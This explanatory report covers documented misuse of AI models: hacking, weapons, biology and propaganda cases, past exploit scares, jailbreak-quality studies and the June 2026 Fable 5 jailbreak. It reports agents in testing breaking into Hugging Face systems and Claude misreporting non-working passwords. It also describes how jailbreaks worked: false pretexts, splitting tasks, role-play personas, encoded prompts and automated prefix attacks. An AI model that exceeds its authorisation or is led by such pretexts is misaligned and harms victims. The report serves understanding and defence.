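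Anthropic (2025) uses the term "vibe hacking" for attacks in which the criminal sets a general goal and an AI agent examines the victim's network, writes the necessary programs and runs them. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (reported by OODA Loop). A later Anthropic report describes people as still very much directing the work, which suggests Klein overstated the agent's independence.

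Tenable (2025) notes that the hacker had reached all 17 organisations before Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic then built a classifier for this type of activity and added a new detection method. Its earlier safeguards evidently didn't cover such activity well enough.

#### The espionage campaign of 2025

A more ambitious case followed within weeks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

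The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to many copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, while a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes checking the results and approving what to take. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs for testing security.

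The operators got past Claude's safety training by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude couldn't check this claim, and each job looked reasonable by itself. This was a jailbreak in the broad sense, since it got the model to do what its training should have prevented, but it didn't require the encodings or optimised text that researchers study.

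Claude's mistakes sometimes hindered the operation. It reported finding passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. That limited the damage but couldn't reverse it. The group seems to have passed lasting access to some networks on to other teams, who could use it without Claude.

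#### Hacking cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the hacking cases show how varied the attackers were.

| Who acted | What Claude contributed | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it, sorted stolen data | Took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
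| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Searched apps for exposed passwords and keys, explored victims' networks | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another firm |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Helped write an exploit and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Got into at least 14 of 42 political and related targets, and exposed people by name |
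| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Took students' data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |

Stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, played a large part in these cases. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and some of the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's keys after finding them. The victim then paid for the attacker's use of the model, which appeared under the victim's name. This weakens monitoring and account bans, because the activity appears to come from a trusted customer whom the AI company can't simply ban.

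Anthropic found no entirely new methods. The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, but a few people could now exploit them faster. One attacker went from a single stolen code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Limits on access worked better in at least one case. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed.

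None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. Their stronger safeguards may be part of the reason. But Fable had been on sale for only part of the period, and the attackers were doing well enough with older models.

### Weapons and biology

A team in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The team was also developing longer-range missiles. According to Anthropic, the safeguards blocked many of the team's requests but not all. The team hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed it.

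The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the team produced a usable weapon. The company's investigators found the team and banned its accounts, but by then the team had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

In another case, safeguards had much less to detect. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both military and civilian uses. Thousands of honest businesses ask for the same help every day. The manager's briefings to a director openly described how to get round European trade controls, but most of the requests involved other documents that lacked this context.

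The biological cases are harder to judge. Anthropic describes five groups or individuals whose research could have helped a weapons programme, but it doesn't accuse any of them of intending harm, and it reports no resulting attack or accident. All had hidden their location to use Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The safeguards worked quite differently from case to case:

- A classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The platform serving these researchers later sent such requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the operator, who was back within days.
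- Classifiers on the stronger models kept a bird flu researcher on two of the weakest, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller got Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application about a family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unhindered. The classifiers were there to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were trained scientists studying new compounds that might also become medicines.

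The classifiers made a real difference where they covered the work, but not for research that might lead equally well to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is to vet the users. Vetting wouldn't solve the problem of researchers who don't know what their work is for. Anthropic's example is the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

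### Covert propaganda

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that planted articles in the press. The Russian operators used an invented persona to run a supposed research centre. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The employees wrote much of the centre's published material themselves.

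According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. They also used it for some fake leaked documents. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operators disguised their location with VPNs, services that route traffic through another country. They had to evade that access limit, but their requests for progress reports contained nothing the model would refuse.

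The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale. Both were the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, Antoniuk reports, whereas the Iranian operation's AI-written comments attracted little attention.

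A refusal can still hinder misuse. ChatGPT refused to help an individual linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Such requests are hard to recognise as misuse individually, but an investigator can learn a great deal from them about who is involved and what they are doing.

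Attackers also adapt to refusals. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, aiming to get security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories based on anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected those people, but the propaganda continued until Anthropic removed the account after a tip from outside investigators.

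Distribution seems to matter more than the amount of text. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little response. The radio station reached real listeners because it already had an audience. A large audience doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

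### How much did the models add?

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. It can't be measured properly from these cases, because nobody ran the same operation without the model. Anthropic believes that the 2026 hackers did work that would previously have required whole teams. The speed of the attacks makes this plausible, but skilled criminals were breaking into companies in similar ways long before they had AI agents.

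A controlled trial gives similar groups of people the same task, with and without a model. OpenAI ran a similar study on biological threats, comparing people who had a language model with people who had the internet. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said they thought it was much better than earlier studies, which hadn't included the internet as a baseline.

Critics objected that the study tested the wrong part of the problem. A would-be attacker needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as information, and the study didn't examine whether a model helps with the first three. The study is also nearly three years old. Anthropic says its tests showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

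The users' behaviour provides a little indirect evidence. People hid their location, bought access from unauthorised resellers and came back after being banned, so they must have found the models useful. That doesn't show whether the models saved them a few hours or let them do something they couldn't have done otherwise.

### What is missing from the record

Most of these cases were reported by the companies whose models people misused. Each company sees only its own service and publishes only some of what it finds. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, so they aren't typical and can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

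The companies also have reasons to publish these reports. A report about catching spies makes a company look vigilant, and one about the damage its model could do can also advertise the model. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the press repeats Anthropic's claims although nobody can verify them. The complaint is partly fair, since outsiders can't inspect the conversations, but some cases have independent support. In July 2026 Microsoft described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to the suspected Russian spies, and the outside investigators who supplied the tip about the radio station had independently identified the people involved.

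The largest gap in the record is misuse that nobody detected. A company that catches ten operations can't tell from that number whether it caught nearly all of them or one in a hundred. Careful attackers are also less likely to appear in the record than careless ones, such as those who asked a chatbot to polish reports about their own secret work. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no AI company has a conversation to review, so the misuse comes to light only if a victim or an investigator finds it.

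## Which feared exploits turned out to do little harm, and why?

Some exploits that caused great alarm did little harm, including fake news from OpenAI's GPT-2, deepfakes in the 2024 elections and flaws in most of the world's processors. Sceptics cite this record as a reason to worry less about new jailbreaks. Whether they are right depends on why so little happened. There are five likely explanations:

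- The exploit gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get.
- Attackers had cheaper or easier ways to do the same thing.
- Somebody fixed the flaw in time.
- The technology wasn't yet good enough to do what people feared.
- The harm happened, but nobody noticed it or traced it to the exploit.

It matters why an exploit did little harm, because some of these reasons stop applying when a better model comes out. If the harm happened but nobody noticed it, the fear was justified.

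### GPT-2 and automated fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and released a version less than a tenth of its size. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

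OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months. Its report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A good sample from the full model usually took a few tries |
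| May | 355 million | Many other groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for The New York Times |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found the full model only slightly more credible than the August version |

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual misuse. It kept watching forums where people talk about disinformation, malware and fraud. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that discussion of misuse rose and fell with media coverage and that no successful misuse had followed. Professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups.

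Withholding GPT-2 probably did little to prevent harm. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and after November anyone could download the full version, but little harm followed.

GPT-2's limited ability better explains why it did little harm. OpenAI estimated that the full model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and did much worse on technical ones. Readers found some of its articles credible, but a person had picked those articles from the model's output. A propagandist would have had to do the same sorting, so the model would have saved much less work. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since skilled groups don't discuss their operations in public and OpenAI's detector was too inaccurate to rely on alone.

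OpenAI warned in 2019 and 2020 that misuse would become more likely as models grew more reliable. By 2026 covert propagandists were using language models in their daily work, so the 2019 fear had some basis, though it was premature.

### Role-play jailbreaks and criminal chatbots

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, users were getting past its refusals by asking it to play a character who had no rules. The best-known was DAN, short for "do anything now". Many people feared that anyone could get instructions for making explosives, drugs or malware this way. But nobody has publicly traced a serious crime from those first months to a role-play jailbreak. OpenAI's fixes can't explain this, because users posted new versions after it blocked the popular ones.

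Van hamme argues in *Jailbreaking* that a successful jailbreak revealed little that people couldn't find through search engines, textbooks or online communities. He adds that attackers choose the easiest method, which is often to download an open-weight model that someone has already modified not to refuse. He offers no data on outcomes, but the argument is plausible for the chatbots of that time, which also made frequent mistakes. He considers this temporary, because more capable models that can act for their users could do more harm.

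Criminal chatbots caused similar alarm in the summer of 2023. A seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT as a chatbot without ethical limits, and a security company showed that it could write a persuasive email asking an employee to pay a fake invoice. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was much weaker than the free version of ChatGPT. The seller closed it within weeks, complaining about the publicity. Others reused the name, and in 2025 researchers found that two later versions were just Grok and Mixtral with instructions to ignore their safety training.

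WormGPT added little because fraudsters could write scam emails unaided or get better ones from a mainstream chatbot by giving an innocent pretext. Hackers later stole data using Claude Code, a much better product, so people who had concluded from WormGPT that criminals had no use for AI were wrong.

### Does a jailbroken model answer worse?

A jailbreak can also be of little use to an attacker because the answers it produces are bad. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of jailbroken answers. Because bomb recipes are hard to grade, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers and then jailbroke them. They instructed or fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention topics such as bombs, so that the model's own safety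 training led it to refuse most of them.

They defined the loss of quality, which they called the jailbreak tax, as

tax = (A − J) / A

where A is the share of questions the model gets right without the added refusals, and J is the share it gets right when a jailbreak has succeeded. A tax of zero means that the jailbroken model answers as well as ever.

How often an attack got past the refusals was a poor predictor of how good the answers were. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. One attack, which used a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly, cut that by up to 91%, to about 8%. The same kind of attack got Claude to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems but reduced its accuracy by as much as 26%. Other attacks, including fine-tuning, barely reduced accuracy.

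Some early jailbreaks were much less useful than their success rates suggested, because they also made the model's answers less accurate. This matters most to beginners, since an expert would notice the mistakes and could switch to a jailbreak that causes fewer of them.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran a similar test on newer models at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and asked harmless but difficult biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

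Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger Llama models. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested hide the question in a code, and the stronger Claude models could read codes that Haiku could not.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks couldn't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The most important exception was an automated attack that searches for text to put in front of a request. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse.

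The tax hasn't disappeared everywhere. The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning than on questions of fact, and in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of them cut performance by 40% on average. The study covers only one company's models and assumes that results on harmless biology carry over to harmful requests. Even so, Zhu and colleagues sensibly advise developers not to count on the tax when they judge a model safe, since it protected people mainly while models were weak.

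### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and many news articles predicted that deepfakes would flood that year's elections.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in a database of AI use in elections compiled by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, which included parodies and open uses such as translating a candidate's speech. For each of the other 39, which were deceptive, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor.

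The most famous case was a phone message in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that the man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. AI was certainly cheaper than an impersonator, but the saving was trivial compared with the $6 million fine and 13 felony charges against the consultant who ordered the call.

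Cruder methods were also far more common. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count from the US election, in which fakes that needed no AI, such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, appeared seven times as often as AI-made ones. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. They argue that such fakes work because people readily accept claims that fit what they already believe, so a more realistic fake adds little.

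*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes part of this explanation, arguing that the cost of making and distributing fakes is not the main limit on their use. According to the paper, influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, fakes did little harm partly because the people using AI had something to lose, and that outcome may not predict what an anonymous operator abroad would do.

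Others question whether the harm was small. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and cementing misleading views of candidates. A tally of deceptive fakes doesn't capture that effect. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI had not driven two of the main false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about migrants eating pets and hurricane relief. But a reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay complained that it left out AI images about the hurricane relief, which some politicians had begged their own supporters to stop sharing.

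Another objection is that the database cannot include fakes that nobody recognised. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it may have gaps, but point to a separate list by the German Marshall Fund that had only 133 entries over a longer period. That list gives their argument some support, but it has the same limitation.

There is good evidence that deepfakes were not the main source of political falsehoods in 2024, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected that better technology would not change the situation. The 2024 elections can't show whether they were right. They made an exception for financial scams, because a more sophisticated video may well help a swindler.

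### Attacks that worked in the laboratory

In 2017 researchers put stickers on a stop sign and got an image classifier to read it as a speed-limit sign. The attack worked on every picture taken in the laboratory and on about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. Since self-driving cars have to read signs, many people concluded that a vandal could cause crashes. The researchers had attacked a classifier they trained themselves, not one from a commercial car. In 2020 a security company did get some older Teslas to misread a slightly altered speed-limit sign and accelerate, but the same trick didn't work on newer cameras.

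No crash has been publicly linked to a sign that someone altered to fool a computer.

Altering stop signs to fool self-driving cars has done little harm, most likely because there are easier ways to cause a crash. Covering or stealing a sign endangers human drivers too and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The attack also doesn't spread, because someone has to visit each sign to alter it.

The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which became public in January 2018, affected most of the world's computers. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the result, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory. Researchers showed that a malicious program could use those traces to work out other programs' data, including passwords. People worried most about cloud computing, where different customers share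 the same machines.

No large theft through either chip flaw has come to light. This is partly because the researchers had told the chip makers months earlier and software updates arrived quickly, though the updates slowed computers down. Attackers also had to run a program on the victim's machine first, and a criminal who can do that can often steal passwords in simpler ways. Unseen harm is harder to rule out here than in most cases, because reading memory like this leaves little or no trace in ordinary logs.

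### The year 2000 fault

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies feared that banking, power and transport would fail on 1 January 2000 and spent heavily on repairs.

In early 1999, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that most affected organisations had started repairs too late and that their accounts of their own progress were unreliable. That September, the committee was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. It thought failures there could raise energy prices and even cause a mild downturn in the United States.

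The date change then passed with few serious problems. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), is subtitled "Crisis Averted". John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's preparations, agreed. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview reprinted by the Co-Intelligence Institute, he credits the repairs with preventing massive disruption. Sceptics concluded instead that consultants and officials had exaggerated the danger.

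The quiet New Year in countries that made thorough repairs can't show which of these views is right. Suppose the fault was equally likely beforehand to be serious or trivial, that a trivial fault always leads to a quiet New Year, and that a serious one does so 95% of the time if repaired. A quiet New Year then lowers the chance that the fault was serious only from 50% to about 49% (0.95 / 1.95). If an unrepaired serious fault led to a quiet New Year only 10% of the time, a quiet New Year without repairs would lower the chance to about 9% (0.1 / 1.1).

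The sceptics' best evidence is therefore the countries that did less, since they too escaped major disruption. Koskinen replied that developing countries relied less on computers, which is reasonable for many of them but less convincing for Italy. These countries may also have benefited from repairs made elsewhere, because a software company that corrects its product can send the new version to customers everywhere.

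Some Y2K failures also went unreported. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said there had been more problems abroad than the press reported because many people were too embarrassed to mention them, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The unreported failures were probably small ones, such as payroll errors, since a national blackout would have been hard to hide.

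Both sides were probably partly right. Repairs prevented many failures, but some forecasts of general breakdown were too gloomy. Only a comparison of similar systems that did and didn't get repairs could show how much of the spending was necessary.

### How many software flaws do attackers use?

Individual cases can be chosen to suit an argument, so it helps to look at software flaws as a whole. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) compared all 192,035 flaws in the main public catalogue up to the end of 2022 with reports from worldwide networks of sensors that look for attacks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors detected attempts to exploit 12,243 of the flaws, or 6.4%.

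Jacobs and colleagues used this data to build the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* later found a similar share in a larger catalogue. In May 2026, Jacobs's company, Empirical Security, announced a fifth version of EPSS in a press release that gives a much lower share (Empirical Security, 2026).

 

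*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses another measure. It compares how many flaws were newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of 2026 with how many were published in those six months.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Flaws with attempted attacks, 2016–2022 | 6.4% |
| Cyentia Institute | Flaws with any recorded attack | about 6% |
| Empirical Security | Flaws "ever exploited" | about 2.5% |
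| Garrity | New exploited flaws relative to new published flaws | 1.4% |

The figure of 2.5% is too low to be the share of flaws that attackers have ever tried to use, and about 6% is the better estimate. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* puts the catalogue at more than 318,000 flaws, and 2.5% of that is about 8,000. Jacobs and colleagues had already counted over 12,000 exploited flaws by 2022. The company also gives 0.025 as the score of a random guess in its accuracy test, so the 2.5% may describe the flaws that attackers used during the test period.

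Few published software flaws lead to widespread attacks. About 6% are exploited at all, and the Cyentia Institute found that attacks on fewer than 5% of those reached more than one organisation in ten. That is at most about three published flaws in 1,000.

Quick repair can't be the main reason many feared flaws did little harm. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the typical company fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws each month, a rate that would leave about half still open after four months. Attackers ignore most of these unrepaired flaws, presumably because a few reliable ones are enough. Old flaws also remain useful to them. In the Cyentia Institute's data, 38% of attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier.

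The sensors mostly detect known patterns of attack, so they may miss a careful intruder who uses a flaw against a single target. They also record attempts, many of which fail.

Flaws found with AI have so far followed the same pattern. Garrity identified 1,061 of them and found confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3%. He concludes that the danger has been real but modest, and that the hype has exceeded the evidence. However, many of these flaws are new, and attacks often begin months after a flaw is published. The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026.

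No one can tell from a low average which flaws are safe to ignore. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that, of the flaws attackers are known to have used, fewer than 20% had an EPSS score above 50% at any time before the attacks were confirmed. The 50% threshold is demanding, since a flaw with a 10% chance of attack in the next month already deserves attention. But more than a fifth of the flaws had no score at all before the attacks were confirmed.

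### Flaws that did great harm

In May 2017 attackers released a program called WannaCry, which encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and demanded payment to restore them. Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. WannaCry spread by itself through a flaw in Windows, using an attack tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix two months before, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

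Log4Shell, a flaw in the free logging component Log4j, became public in December 2021. It let an attacker take control of a server by getting the server to log a piece of text, and an enormous number of programs contained Log4j. Criminals and state-backed groups began exploiting the flaw almost immediately, and organisations spent months finding every copy of Log4j. Even so, a US government review board concluded in July 2022 that the outcome had been milder than many experts predicted, though it warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or more.

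Both flaws let attackers break in remotely without a password and automate the attack against huge numbers of machines. The altered road signs and the processor flaws each lacked at least one of these advantages. A universal jailbreak has some of them, because anyone can copy a working prompt for free. Closed models are easier to patch than Windows was in 2017, but open-weight models are more like the Windows machines that were never patched.

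### When the record stops being a guide

Past false alarms are a good reason to expect less harm from the next exploit of the same kind, but a short run of them proves little. If one exploit in four did serious harm, ten in a row would still do no serious harm about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

The record is a much poorer guide to a model that can do something new. GPT-2's failure to produce a wave of propaganda is some evidence about other models that write equally unreliable text, but almost none about a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. Nobody had set out to misuse the agents, so the incident is a different kind of risk from deliberate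 misuse, but a malicious user could want the same ability.

Epoch AI notes that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. Those tests were a better guide than the outcomes of earlier scares. Assessing a new jailbreak requires estimating how much more an attacker could do with the unlocked model, and repeating the estimate whenever models improve.

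## Was the Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 dangerous, and how is that judged?

The jailbreak that led to Claude Fable 5 being taken off the market in June 2026 was probably not very dangerous. It got the model to find software flaws that several weaker models could also find. But most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose, and that evidence covers only the flaws in one report. The US government was more worried about what later jailbreaks might make possible. At the time there was no agreed way to grade how dangerous a jailbreak was, and Anthropic has since proposed one.

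### From release to return

Anthropic released its new model on 9 June in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strictest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's models to defend computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 was built on the same model, its safety depended on its safeguards.

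On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive based on export controls, the rules that limit which foreign countries and people can obtain sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the directive. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

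*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government had apparently never before forced a commercial AI product offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on future releases, and tell it about malicious activity.

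### What Amazon's researchers found

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and is a Glasswing partner, but most public details of its report come from Anthropic.

Anthropic's account of the jailbreak became a little more serious over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (12 June 2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic called the flaws minor and previously known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, when it called the behaviour a borderline case for its safeguards.

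Anthropic called the jailbreak "borderline", meaning that it had reached only into the safety margin of probably harmless requests. It said the technique involved nothing beyond routine defensive work. That fairly describes finding simple flaws, but it fits the exploit code less well. Anthropic's own categories put exploit development in the high-risk class, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. However, security staff also write exploit code to prove that a flaw is real, so the code wasn't necessarily a usable weapon.

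Accounts also differ on how many jailbreaks there were. Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that officials heard about jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. Many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

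If that is right, an attacker who used the jailbreak to find these flaws gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models found the flaws without any jailbreak. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge, by all accounts.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Anthropic ran it and published no success rates, so an outsider can't tell whether Haiku succeeded at the first attempt or the fiftieth. The amount of help the weaker models had also matters, because finding a flaw somewhere in a large program is much harder than recognising it when someone points to the right few lines.

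A test on easy flaws can't show what the jailbreak would have done with hard ones. A more informative test would use Amazon's technique on programs whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found them, the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but its account gives no results from such a test.

Anthropic also cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The endorsement is striking because it comes from the department that had imposed the controls, but the public learned of it from Anthropic. It also covers the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't settle how dangerous Amazon's technique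 was.

### Why the government acted

The directive did not explain the government's concern in detail. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the directive followed when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. According to CyberScoop, officials feared that users would jailbreak Fable 5 and gain abilities that Anthropic had said could do enormous damage, and Amazon's report convinced them that this was about to happen.

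On this view, the report was a warning that the safeguards might soon fail more badly, and the particular flaws hardly mattered. Showing that Haiku could find the same flaws therefore doesn't address that worry.

Some evidence supported the government's view. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The institute had also developed an automated attack in February 2026 that made jailbreaks of closed models easier to find. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

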